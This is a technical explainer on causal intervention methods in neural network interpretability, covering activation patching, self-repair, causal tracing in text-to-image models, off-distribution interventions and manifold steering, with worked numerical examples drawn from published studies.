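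The values written into M also have to come from the two runs being compared. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) state in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* that replacing an activation moves a model's output only if that activation mediates the input's effect. The threshold example is an exception, because unit a affects the output only at values that neither run produces. The paper's experiments are better protected against this problem because, for questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, they moved the activation between averages from prompts with different answers. The endpoints therefore reflect changes that the input itself produces.

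### What transplanting and restoring each miss

Suppose two activations, b and c, both equal z1, and z1 goes from 0 to 1. The output depends on b and c, and the experimenter tests b.

| | y = max(b, c) | y = min(b, c) | y = (b + c)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect of the direction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect added by transplanting b into the baseline run | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Effect removed by restoring b in the changed run | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

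In both networks, b and c respond identically to the direction. When the output is the maximum of b and c, transplanting b alone raises the output, but restoring b removes none of the effect because c is still at 1. When the output is the minimum, transplanting b alone does nothing because c is still at 0, but restoring b removes the whole effect. An experimenter who only transplanted b would conclude that it carries the whole effect in the first network and none of it in the second, and one who only restored b would conclude the reverse.

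Transplanting therefore tests whether the change in M is sufficient to produce the effect when everything else stays at baseline, and restoring tests whether it is necessary for the effect when everything else has changed. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the same two experiments for language models, using a "clean" prompt that produces some behaviour and a "corrupted" prompt that does not. They use "denoising" for copying clean activations into the corrupted run and "noising" for copying corrupted activations into the clean run. If a direction adds a smile, the changed run corresponds to the clean one, so transplanting is denoising and restoring is noising.

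*reward-lens* (2026), which documents a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, lists noising as a measure of necessity and denoising as a measure of sufficiency. It is easy to forget that both labels depend on the direction of the comparison. In the maximum network, if z1 goes from 1 to 0 instead, transplanting b into the baseline run changes nothing, and restoring b in the changed run removes the whole effect. In the same network, b has therefore gone from sufficient and unnecessary to necessary and insufficient. A claim of necessity or sufficiency should name the two runs and the direction of the change.

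Running both experiments can still miss a unit that carries the effect. Let y = max(min(b, c), min(d, e)), with all four activations equal to z1. Transplanting b alone adds nothing, because c is still at 0. Restoring b alone removes nothing, because d and e are still at 1. Only experiments on groups of units show that b contributes, and a layer of 512 units already has 130,816 pairs. Mueller suggests building a group greedily, one unit at a time, and using varied inputs, since two units that are interchangeable on one kind of input may behave differently on another.

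Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for these patterns in GPT-2 small, an early language model. One task was to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They searched twice for the important connections between components, once by noising and once by denoising. They classed connections found only by noising as AND, which behave like the minimum, those found only by denoising as OR, which behave like the maximum, and those found by both as additive.

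Chen and colleagues then removed one or two connections into the same component, 30 times for each component. For AND connections, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR connections, removing one did little. For additive connections, removing two did considerably more damage than removing one. The single removals partly repeat the test that sorted the connections, so comparing one removal with two is more informative. Additive connections end up in the wrong class if one search keeps many more connections than the other, so the researchers kept the two numbers about equal.

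In the parts of the network that they mapped, OR connections almost always came from components with the same function, while AND connections usually came from components with different functions. This is plausible because components that do the same job can replace each other. A year earlier, Mueller had noted that nobody had shown fully redundant, simultaneously active causes in a large language model, and that the effects of several causes usually add up. The OR connections in GPT-2 small may include such causes, but they may also include backups that become active only after an intervention.

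An activation's place in the network also affects the result. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its stored activation already includes the information the head copied. In an image generator, activations near the output likewise tend to score well on transplanting, because they contain the results of earlier layers.

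To trace a chain of activations, the experimenter can send a transplanted value to only one later component while all others receive the original value. Heimersheim and Nanda call this path patching. It distinguishes a network in which component A affects the output through component B from one in which A affects the output directly while B amplifies A's signal. Ordinary patching gives the same results for both.

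The experimenter can also treat an intermediate activation as the outcome. Mueller did this in Pythia-70M, a small language model, with a feature that helps continue numbered lists. An earlier search had kept only features that affected the final answer, so it showed no source for this feature, which appeared in the fourth layer. Mueller instead searched for causes of the feature itself and found a chain that ran from detectors of single numbers to detectors of number sequences, and then to detectors of increasing sequences.

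### When later layers compensate

Restoring an activation may remove little of an effect because later layers compensate for the change. In their work on the Hydra effect, McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with the equation y = x + f. Normally x equals some value u and f is 0, but if x takes any other value, f becomes u. Setting x to 0 therefore leaves y at u, even though x supplied the whole output before the intervention. Unlike in the maximum example, where both units are active in the normal run, f is inactive until the experimenter intervenes.

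McGrath and colleagues found this kind of behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's output at a time with its output for other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the word the model had originally preferred. When they replaced the output of a middle layer, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. The compensation followed the lost contribution most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit accounted for 92% of the variance.

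Only part of this compensation resembles a backup. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more than before. Compensation also came from later feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. Some of these layers normally lower the preferred word's score, and they lowered it less after the ablation. At layer 23, they accounted for almost all the compensation. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, so dropout cannot explain why the model tolerates damage.

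Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, asked whether compensation also occurs outside factual prompts and for single attention heads. They replaced individual heads' outputs on a million tokens (words or parts of words) of ordinary training text and calculated

self-repair = change in the correct word's score − change in the head's own contribution.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score, and the score falls by only 0.2 when that contribution is removed, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete on average. It also varied greatly from token to token, so a single correction factor for all ablations would be wrong. On some tokens, the correct word's score rose after the ablation.

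Some heads in the last layer also showed self-repair, even though no later attention or feed-forward layer could compensate for them. Rushing and Nanda traced this to the final normalisation, which divides the hidden state by a measure of its size. Removing a contribution usually makes the hidden state smaller, so the division enlarges what remains. They estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. Many image generators also contain normalisation layers, so an experimenter can't assume that changing one channel leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

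In a network with connections that bypass layers, one can measure how much the later layers compensate by restoring M twice, once while those layers recompute their values and once while they keep their values from the changed run. Suppose a direction raises a score by 2, and restoring M lowers the score by 0.6 when the later layers recompute and by 2 when they are frozen. The later layers have then compensated for 1.4 of the 2 points, or 70% of the loss. In a network without bypasses, freezing an entire later layer would block M's influence, so the experimenter can freeze only some of the later units.

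If other components compensate, a small effect from restoring an activation is hard to interpret, but compensation rarely hides a component completely. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if a backup component replaces 70% of a large contribution, the remaining 30% is usually still visible. Mueller adds that after finding the main component, an experimenter can ablate it and repeat the search, which can reveal the backups.

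### Models that generate in many steps

Because a unit in a diffusion model takes a new value at every denoising step, its activation needs a time index, M_t. The image after one step is the input to the next, so an intervention at one step can change the same unit's activation at all later steps.

For example, suppose a network generates an image in two steps, and the image is a single number that starts at 0. The first step adds h_1 = z1, and the second adds h_2, which equals the image after the first step. The finished image is 2 × z1, so raising z1 from 0 to 1 raises it by 2. Transplanting h_1 alone gives 100% of this effect, because the network then computes h_2 from the altered image. Transplanting h_2 alone gives 50%. The shares overlap because h_2 carries part of h_1's effect.

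An experimenter can also transplant the unit's activation at every step. This tests the activation's effect over the whole run, but it may attribute to the unit an effect that began in another unit. Suppose a different unit, k, adds z1 in the first step, while h is zero in the first step and, as before, equals the image in the second. Transplanting h at both steps gives half the total effect, although h only responded to k's earlier change. Transplanting at a single step, or over a few consecutive steps, shows when the activation matters. To find out what produced it, the experimenter has to intervene earlier.

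In language models, each token has its own activations. McGrath and colleagues note that an activation at one position can never affect an earlier position. It can affect later positions through attention, or by changing the next token the model generates, which then becomes part of the input. An experimenter can separate these effects by patching the activation while feeding the model the baseline text, which keeps the tokens fixed. Measuring only the next token's score also avoids mixing the two effects, but it doesn't show how the effect develops over a paragraph. Steering usually adds the direction again at every new token, so its effect on a long text combines many interventions with the influence of the altered text on later tokens.

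### Causal tracing in text-to-image models

In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used patching to find which layers of Stable Diffusion carry information about objects, styles, colours and actions. In this model, a 12-block text encoder turns a written caption into vectors, and a 70-layer U-Net uses these vectors to generate an image by removing noise. The researchers changed the caption rather than the latent code, but the logic is the same.

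They first ran the model normally on a caption, such as one for an object in the style of Van Gogh. In a second run, they added random noise to the vector for "Van Gogh", which made the style disappear. They then repeated the noisy run with one layer's activations copied from the normal run. If the style returned, they called the layer causal. For the U-Net, they copied the layer's activations at every denoising step. They judged the images by CLIP-Score, an automatic measure of how well an image fits a caption, and used human ratings on ten prompts per property to set the threshold for success.

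In the U-Net, many layers could restore a property, and the set of layers differed between properties. The first self-attention layer, which lets parts of the image exchange information, restored style but not objects, colours or actions. In the text encoder, only the output of the first self-attention layer at the subject's last token, such as "Gogh", restored all four properties.

Because this method, which Basu and colleagues call causal tracing, uses only transplanting, it shows that a layer's activations are sufficient to restore the style, but not that they are necessary. When transplants work across many layers, there are also at least two possible explanations. Several layers may each hold enough information alone, like b and c in the maximum example, or the information may pass through one layer after another, so that a transplant works at any of them.

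Copying at every step also makes the results harder to interpret. After the first few steps of the normal run, the image already has traces of Van Gogh's style, and the U-Net's activations reflect that image as well as the caption. A layer copied from this run may therefore supply parts of a finished picture. This could explain why some U-Net layers could still bring the image close to the original when Basu and colleagues added noise to the entire caption. They take this result as a sign that active causal states can bypass the caption completely. But it shows only that these layers can carry the content of the picture, not that they store knowledge about styles or objects. The text encoder runs only once per image, so its results don't have this problem.

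The method transferred poorly to newer models. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found a single causal state in the text encoder of another Stable Diffusion version, but not in SD-XL or DeepFloyd. Only about 5% of the layers in SD-XL's U-Net were causal, and DeepFloyd's U-Net had no strong causal states. They suggest that a single state arises only when a model uses just one CLIP text encoder, since SD-XL combines two and DeepFloyd uses a different kind. This fits the models they tested, but they tested too few to rule out other differences as the cause.

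They also proposed LocoGen, which intervenes on the caption's path into the U-Net. The caption enters through cross-attention layers, which normally all receive the same text. LocoGen gives a few adjacent layers a different caption, for instance one without the artist's name, and checks whether the style disappears. Considering only adjacent layers keeps the search short. SD-XL has 70 cross-attention layers, so there are 68 groups of three neighbours, compared with 54,740 groups of any three. But the search would miss layers that act together but are far apart in the network.

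In the original Stable Diffusion model, changing the caption for two adjacent layers was enough to remove a style. In SD-XL, it took three layers for style and five for objects, in different places. In DeepFloyd, the location depended on the prompt, and different layers controlled the pictures of the British monarch and the US president.

Basu and colleagues say LocoGen measures the layers' direct effect on the image. In the terms used above, it measures the part of the caption's effect that enters through the chosen layers, including its consequences in later layers and steps. This may explain why LocoGen could remove a style through two cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion, even though such layers were mostly not causal in the 2023 experiments. If the style needs several layers to receive the artist's name, copying one layer's activations into a noisy run won't restore the style,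 but withholding the name from two layers can remove it, as with the minimum. The methods also differ in how they alter the caption and in how many layers they change at once, so this explanation remains untested.

### Tracing and editing

Researchers often trace an effect because they want to change it permanently, for example by making a model forget an artist's style. However, the weights of the layer that carries the style may not be the best place to edit. Mueller cites a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues which found that the components tracing identified as most important were not the most effective places to edit.

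A simple network shows how this can happen. Let y = h + k, where h = z1 and k is always 0 because its weights are 0. Tracing correctly finds that h carries the entire effect of z1. But an editor can remove the effect by changing the weights so that either h = 0 or k = −z1. Tracing can't identify the second edit because it only describes the path that the effect takes with the current weights, and the edit depends on what k could compute with other weights.

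Mueller asks, but doesn't test, whether edits at the traced location work less well than expected partly because tracing misses redundant causes. If b and c each suffice to produce an effect, c will still produce it after b is edited. If missed causes are the problem, editing the whole group of redundant components should work better than editing any other place. But a complete list of causes may not help if the earlier explanation is right and the problem is that editing doesn't depend on the current path.

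In Stable Diffusion's text encoder, tracing did predict where editing works. In a 2023 study, Basu and colleagues changed one weight matrix in a self-attention layer so that the vector for a concept, such as an artist's name, would produce the output of a replacement concept. Editing the first layer, which tracing had identified, removed styles and objects and updated facts. The same edit in any of the other 11 layers left the images largely unchanged. If tracing and editing were unrelated, the chance that the traced layer would be the one that worked was 1 in 12. This is reasonably good evidence for that encoder and that way of editing, but it doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues' finding, which concerns other components.

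LocoGen's locations also supported successful edits in most of the models tested. This agreement is less surprising because the search and the edit are nearly the same intervention. LocoGen changes the text that enters two weight matrices in each chosen layer, and the edit rewrites those matrices so that the original text has a similar effect. To find where to edit, an experimenter can therefore learn more from an intervention that imitates the planned edit than from one that restores a layer's activations.

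## What if the intervention puts the model in a state it never reaches on its own?

An intervention that forces a model into an unusual state still has a real effect, because the network computes its output from whatever values it receives. But the effect may depend on computations that never happen in normal use. If so, we learn little from it about how the model normally produces a smile or an [s].

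A state can be off-distribution in two ways. The latent code may lie outside the range from which codes are sampled, though the generator still computes every activation from it in the usual way. Or an intervention on the activations may combine values that no latent code produces together, even if each value is normal on its own.

### Latent codes outside the sampled range

In the speech GAN described earlier, Beguš and Zhou moved z11 as far as −15, although training used only values between −1 and 1. The length of the latent code, which is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, shows how unusual this is. A number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 has an average square of 1/3, so for 100 latents

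typical length = √(100 × 1/3) ≈ 5.8

length with z11 at −15 = √(225 + 99 × 1/3) ≈ 16.1

Ordinary codes have lengths close to 5.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.26, and no code within the training range can be longer than 10. A single latent has a standard deviation of 1/√3, or about 0.58, so a value of −15 is 26 standard deviations from the mean.

Checking only a code's length can miss a code that training could never produce. With z11 at 4.5, the typical length is 7.3, which is less than 10, but training never used a value of 4.5. Some possible codes also practically never occur. When Beguš set seven latents to 1 or −1, all 100 values were within the training range, but the chance that seven random latents all fall within 0.1 of those values is about one in 1.3 billion.

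The activations may look less abnormal than the code. Suppose a unit in the first layer adds up all 100 latents with weights of equal size. Moving z11 from 0 to −15 shifts this sum by 2.6 times its ordinary standard deviation, which is unusual but not extraordinary. But no ordinary code can produce the pattern across the layer, in which thousands of units shift at once in proportion to their weights for z11. An experimenter who checked the units one at a time could easily miss this pattern.

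Testing extreme values is reasonable because a large move may amplify a latent's function that is too faint to see within the training range. For z11, Beguš's regressions on ordinary clips had already found an effect on [s] with the same sign as the effect at −15. Earlier tests of latents such as z90 and z4 also showed that leaving the range doesn't produce an [s] by itself. But an experimenter who had tested only extreme values would have grouped z11 with z41 and z98, whose effect appears mostly outside the training range.

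Three experiments could distinguish amplification from a new mechanism:

1. Set z11 to 1 and then to −1 in 1,000 random codes and count the clips with an [s]. If the shares were 4% and 10%, the difference of 6 percentage points would have a standard error of about 1.1 points even without pairing, so this number of codes would be enough to measure a fairly small effect.
2. Compare how the activations change between 1 and −1 with how they change between −1 and −15. If the same units respond in the same proportions, the larger move amplifies the ordinary effect. If it switches on units that are at zero in every ordinary clip, those units may form a new path to the [s].
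3. Take ordinary clips that contain an [s] and reset the activations behind the four spikes to the values they have in similar clips without one. If the hiss disappears, the generator also uses these activations in its normal range.

The third experiment is the most informative because it starts from an [s] that the generator produced on its own. But it also changes activations directly, so it can create the second kind of off-distribution state.

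### Activation patterns that no code produces

Copying an activation from another run can put the model in a state it never reaches on its own, even though the copied value occurred naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows why. Suppose a layer has two units whose ordinary activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the edge of the disc. Combining the first unit's value from (1, 0) with the second unit's value from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc.

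They prove that swapping coordinates always keeps activations within the ordinary set only if every value of each unit can occur with every combination of values of the others. A convex set, one without dents or holes, must then be a box with sides parallel to the axes. The activations of a trained network rarely fill such a box because the units share latent causes, which is also why swapping channels is rarely faithful in Besserve and colleagues' sense.

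Grant and colleagues also give an example in which the output makes such a swap look like a success. Let a layer have four activations and let the output be

y = h1 − h2 + ½h3 + ½h4.

In ordinary runs h1 always equals h2, so the two cancel and only h3 and h4 affect the output. One run has the activations (1, 1, 1, 1) and an output of 1, and another has (3, 3, −1, −1) and an output of −1. Copying h2 from the second run into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and changes the output to −1, the same as in the second run. An experimenter would conclude that h2 carries the difference between the runs. But that difference normally comes entirely from h3 and h4, and the patch worked only because it broke the balance between h1 and h2. Grant and colleagues consider such exact balances unlikely in practice, but the example shows that a patch can use a natural value and produce the expected output without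 working through the model's natural mechanism.

To see how common off-distribution states are, Grant and colleagues examined three methods used on Llama language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing a hidden state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS learns a change of coordinates in which one block of numbers should represent a chosen variable, then swaps that block between runs. They measured the earth mover's distance between altered and natural hidden states, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to match the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than that between comparable sets of natural states.

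### Harmless and harmful divergence

Leaving the natural distribution doesn't always matter. If the next layer multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix W, and the intervention adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's output is unchanged. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless to claims about the layer's overall computation. In their second case, later layers use only the sign of a number, so replacing 0.2 with 5 doesn't change the behaviour, even if it creates a combination of values that never occurs naturally.

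Divergence is harmful, or "pernicious" in their terms, when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive in ordinary runs but affects the output after the intervention. Their main example has four inputs and three units, each followed by a ReLU:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h1 + 0.25h2 + 0.5h4 − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h2 − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the experimenter adds it to the class B states to turn them into class A.

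| State | Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, shifted | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, shifted | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Midpoint of the A states | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

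The shift turns both B states into class A. It changes the first entirely through unit 3, which is inactive in all four natural states. Grant and colleagues point out that the effect disappears if this shifted state is moved to the nearest point between the two natural A states, and they take this as confirmation that the effect came from the divergence. The activity of unit 3 does show that the mechanism is unnatural, but the disappearance is weaker evidence than it seems, because averages of natural states can be as unnatural for a network as states far outside the normal range. Here the nearest point is the midpoint in the last row, which is not a natural state either, and the network does not assign it to class A.

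A hidden pathway can also have an effect that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class and a number that represents the context. When this number is low, the shifted state gives class A as intended, but at 0.9 it gives class C, which none of the natural states would give in that context. An experimenter who tested only low values would miss this dormant change.

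Whether divergence from the model's normal states is harmful depends on the claim being tested. An intervention that works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use can still show that a vector gives control over refusal, but it undermines the claim that the model ordinarily refuses by moving along that vector. A change that doesn't affect the output can also matter if the claim is about the intermediate layers.

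### Steering along the normal activations

If ordinary activations lie on a curve, a straight line between two of them may pass through states that never occur. For example, if the days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 from the centre. It is between about 0.8 and 1.2 from every day, so it doesn't clearly represent any of them. Moving along the circle would instead pass through Tuesday and Wednesday.

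Wurgaft and colleagues compared these two routes in Llama 3.1 8B, using simple addition problems with days, months, letters and people's ages. For each possible answer, they averaged the hidden states at layer 28, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They use the term manifold steering for movement along such a curve, or along a surface if there are two dimensions. They also fitted a curve through the model's ordinary output probabilities and added up how far the outputs strayed from it along each route, with a smaller total meaning more natural outputs.

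| Task | Straight line | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The most likely answer moved through neighbouring values in order along the curve. Along the straight line, probability jumped between distant values, and some of it went to unrelated words near the middle.

The design partly guarantees this result. A curve fitted through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday passes through them on the way from Monday to Thursday, so the model can be expected to answer "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". A second, more independent experiment worked in the opposite direction. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path through natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The paths they found followed the activation curve more closely than a straight line did (R² of 0.77 versus 0.42 for days,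 and 0.47 versus 0.24 for ages). But they searched only 32 of the 64 dimensions in which they had fitted the curve, so they could not have found a very different solution elsewhere in the layer.

Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the next video frame of a car in a valley. Moving its activations in a straight line between two positions produced blurred cars and then a sudden jump, while moving them along the fitted curve made the car climb smoothly. These frames are better evidence than the correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activation and output curves, because the "output" probabilities in this experiment were calculated from the distances between activations, so the two curves were bound to be related.

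In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random integers drawn from a normal distribution, so the correct output was a whole distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched that distribution. They tried to shift the predicted mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Adding half the difference between the average activations for means of 300 and 700 moved the mean but made the predictions much too spread out. Following a curve through the activations for intermediate means kept the spread close to 100.

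In a variant, they chose the path using the weights of linear probes instead of the activations. This preserved the spread only for means between about 300 and 500, so accounting for curvature doesn't guarantee a natural path. Sarfati and colleagues worked only with numbers, and Wurgaft and colleagues also chose variables with a known order. It is unclear what the corresponding curve would be for honesty or refusal.

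A fitted manifold adds its own assumptions, because the experimenter decides which averages to connect, in what order, in how many dimensions and how smoothly. There is no day between Tuesday and Wednesday, so nothing in the data shows whether the curve between them is natural. Averaging over prompts also removes whatever is specific to each prompt, and later layers may depend on that information. A curve that gives natural next-word answers may still activate a hidden pathway, which Wurgaft and colleagues' measure could miss because it covers only the outputs.

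If a generator's latent distribution is known, an experimenter can often avoid fitting a curve to the activations. Moving the latent vector z within its normal range gives a path of activations that the generator can produce, even if the path is curved. The experimenter can copy a complete layer from any point on this path, but copying a single channel may still create a combination of activations that the generator can't produce.

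### Training interventions to stay close

Grant and colleagues propose a remedy for interventions learned by optimisation, such as DAS. For each swap, they work out which values the variables should have afterwards, find natural hidden states with those values and average those states. During training, a penalty called the counterfactual latent loss pulls the altered state towards this average. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence from natural states without lowering the share of swaps that gave the expected answer.

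On a small synthetic task, training with only a version of this penalty reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy remained above 99%. The learned coordinates also worked better on classes not used in training, and differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy on those classes across these experiments. The penalty is therefore useful, but these results don't show that the remaining interventions use the natural mechanism. The method requires the correct value of every variable, and it pulls towards an average, which in the three-unit example would not have been a class A state. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike and can't guarantee that no hidden pathway remains.

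### Does distance reveal the wrong mechanism?

The simplest check measures how far the altered activation is from the nearest activation the model produces naturally. A more refined check fits a flat surface to the nearby natural activations and measures the distance from that surface. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether such distances identify successful interventions that work through a hidden pathway.

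In an ordinary network, nobody knows whether an intervention succeeded by activating a pathway that normal prompts leave inactive. Researchers therefore planted such pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Each pathway responded only to activation just above the highest level that any of their prompts produced, so it never affected the models' normal answers to those prompts. After an intervention, the researchers could switch the pathways off to see whether its success had depended on them. They used two tasks, choosing "is" or "are" to match a noun and choosing "he" or "she".

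Each check's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a right-mechanism one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The two distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and never exceeded 0.62 on either task. Interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway were often closer to natural activations than those that succeeded normally, so a small distance is not enough to show that the mechanism is natural. Distance may still be useful for comparing steps of different lengths along one direction, since this comparison mixed several types of intervention of very different sizes.

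Liu and Chen's alternative is to rerun the altered model while keeping each neuron in the later layers within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the preference for that answer disappears. When the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, the best general version of this test scored between 0.82 and 1.00. This is close to a best case, because for some pathways the test switches off the units the researchers planted. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural, the scores for the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. First moving the later activations towards nearby natural ones raised most of these scores to between 0.73 and 0.85, but one stayed at 0.48.

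Planted pathways show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on the noun task when the researchers searched for an intervention while excluding the directions the model ordinarily uses. Ordinary patching is therefore probably safer than searching until an intervention works, though the test would have missed most unnatural combinations of normal values.

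The size of a safe step depends on where such pathways begin. Liu and Chen placed their thresholds between 0.05 and 0.8 standard deviations above the highest natural level, so a fairly small step beyond the normal range could cross them. An experimenter can shorten the step until the altered states are about as far from each other as natural ones are, and check whether the effect persists. An effect that appears only with larger steps is suspect. An effect that persists still isn't proof, because in the example with balanced activations, even a tiny change to h2 changes the output.

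When h2 always equals h1, resampling works better if the experimenter copies h2 from a run in which h1 has nearly the same value as in the target run, rather than from any run. The copied value is then almost the same as the original, so the output hardly changes, correctly indicating that h2 has no separate role in ordinary runs. With hundreds of channels, close matches are hard to find, and the experimenter may have to match only the channels most strongly correlated with the one being tested.

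### A control position with the same drift

Another control is to make an equally large change somewhere else and see whether it has the same effect. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used this control in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* to study how language models rate their own answers. They showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own earlier answer, then asked for its confidence in words, such as "almost certain". They suspected that the model stored its confidence at the line break right after the answer, before the prompt asked for it.

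One test replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which reduced the stated confidence to the lowest class. Restoring the original activation at only the line break at layer 25 then recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at only the next token recovered essentially none (−1.4%).

The two changes were almost equally large. The cosine similarity between the original and corrupted activations was 0.999 at both positions, and the ratio of their lengths was 0.94 at the line break and 0.98 at the next token. If the 24.3% were only a general reaction to a foreign activation, the intervention at the next token should have had a similar effect. The control is strong because it holds constant the model, layer, prompts, type of intervention and approximate amount of drift. A distance measure alone can show only that the disturbance is small,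 but this comparison shows that a disturbance of that size doesn't generally have the effect.

It still leaves some explanations open. Later layers may make little use of the next token, in which case no change there would matter. Drift of the same size could also activate a hidden pathway that exists only at the line break. Cosine similarity also distinguishes activations poorly here, since natural activations from different questions already have similarities of about 0.998 to 1.000. A cosine of 0.999 corresponds to an angle of about 2.6 degrees, and most of the information about confidence must lie in differences of about that size.

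When Kumaran and colleagues steered confidence with the larger of their two main strengths, the similarity fell to between 0.992 and 0.995. This is outside the natural range, although they write that all their interventions stayed within it. A similarity of 0.992 corresponds to an angle of about 7.3 degrees, compared with 3.6 degrees for 0.998. The results at the smaller strength, where the similarity at the line break was 0.999, are therefore better evidence about normal operation.

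A further experiment used the line break for both the test and the control, which dealt with the objection that the next token might be inert. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the line break's activation in a high-confidence question with one from another question, which the model had answered with either high or low confidence. Both replacements came from a question and answer of similar length. The low-confidence activation lowered the stated confidence by more than the high-confidence one did, and putting a high-confidence activation into a low-confidence question raised it.

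## Does the direction change only the property it is named after?

Suppose moving a face generator's latent code along a direction v makes faces look older, adds glasses, and raises the activation of a unit h. The unit may respond only to the part of the change that produces the glasses. In that case, moving along v raises h, but a researcher who calls v the age direction may wrongly conclude that age raises it.

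Apparent age is a property of the finished image, which the generator computes after h, so the claim about age can only mean that changes to the code which alter apparent age and nothing else also alter h. To test this, an experimenter needs either a direction that changes age alone or several directions that mix the properties in different proportions. Suppose that v raises an age score by 1, a glasses score by 0.4 and h by 0.8, and that a second direction raises the glasses score by 1 and h by 2 without affecting age. If the effects are additive, glasses account for 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, which is the whole increase in h along v, and age accounts for none of it.

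### How a direction comes to mix properties

Properties that often occur together in the training photographs are usually correlated in the latent space too. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) looked for directions in Progressive GAN, a face generator trained on celebrity portraits. They used a classifier to score 500,000 generated faces for age, gender, glasses, smiling and head pose. For each property, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and fitted a flat boundary between the latent codes of the two groups. The property's direction is the unit vector n perpendicular to that boundary.

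If each score is proportional to nᵀz and z is standard normal, the correlation between two scores equals n1ᵀn2, the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The measured values roughly agree with this model.

| Properties | Cosine between directions | Correlation in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and glasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gender and glasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
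| Smiling and gender | −0.10 | −0.08 |

Positive values mean that older faces, male faces and glasses tend to occur together. *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) also scored the training photographs and found correlations very close to those in the generated faces. The correlations therefore depend on the dataset. For example, smiling and gender are uncorrelated in the celebrity portraits but correlated in FFHQ, a collection of photographs from Flickr.

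The linear model is only an approximation. It predicts that a step along the glasses direction changes the age score by as many standard deviations as an equal step along the age direction changes the glasses score. But when Shen and colleagues moved 2,000 faces along each direction, adding glasses raised the age score a lot, while ageing the faces barely changed the glasses score. Glasses are rare in the training photographs, so perhaps a moderate step towards old age brings few faces close to having them.

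The labelled examples can also make a direction change more than one property. The 10,000 oldest-looking faces include more men and more people with glasses than the 10,000 youngest-looking ones, so a boundary that separates the groups may depend partly on beards and glasses. One remedy is to compare old and young faces that have the same glasses score.

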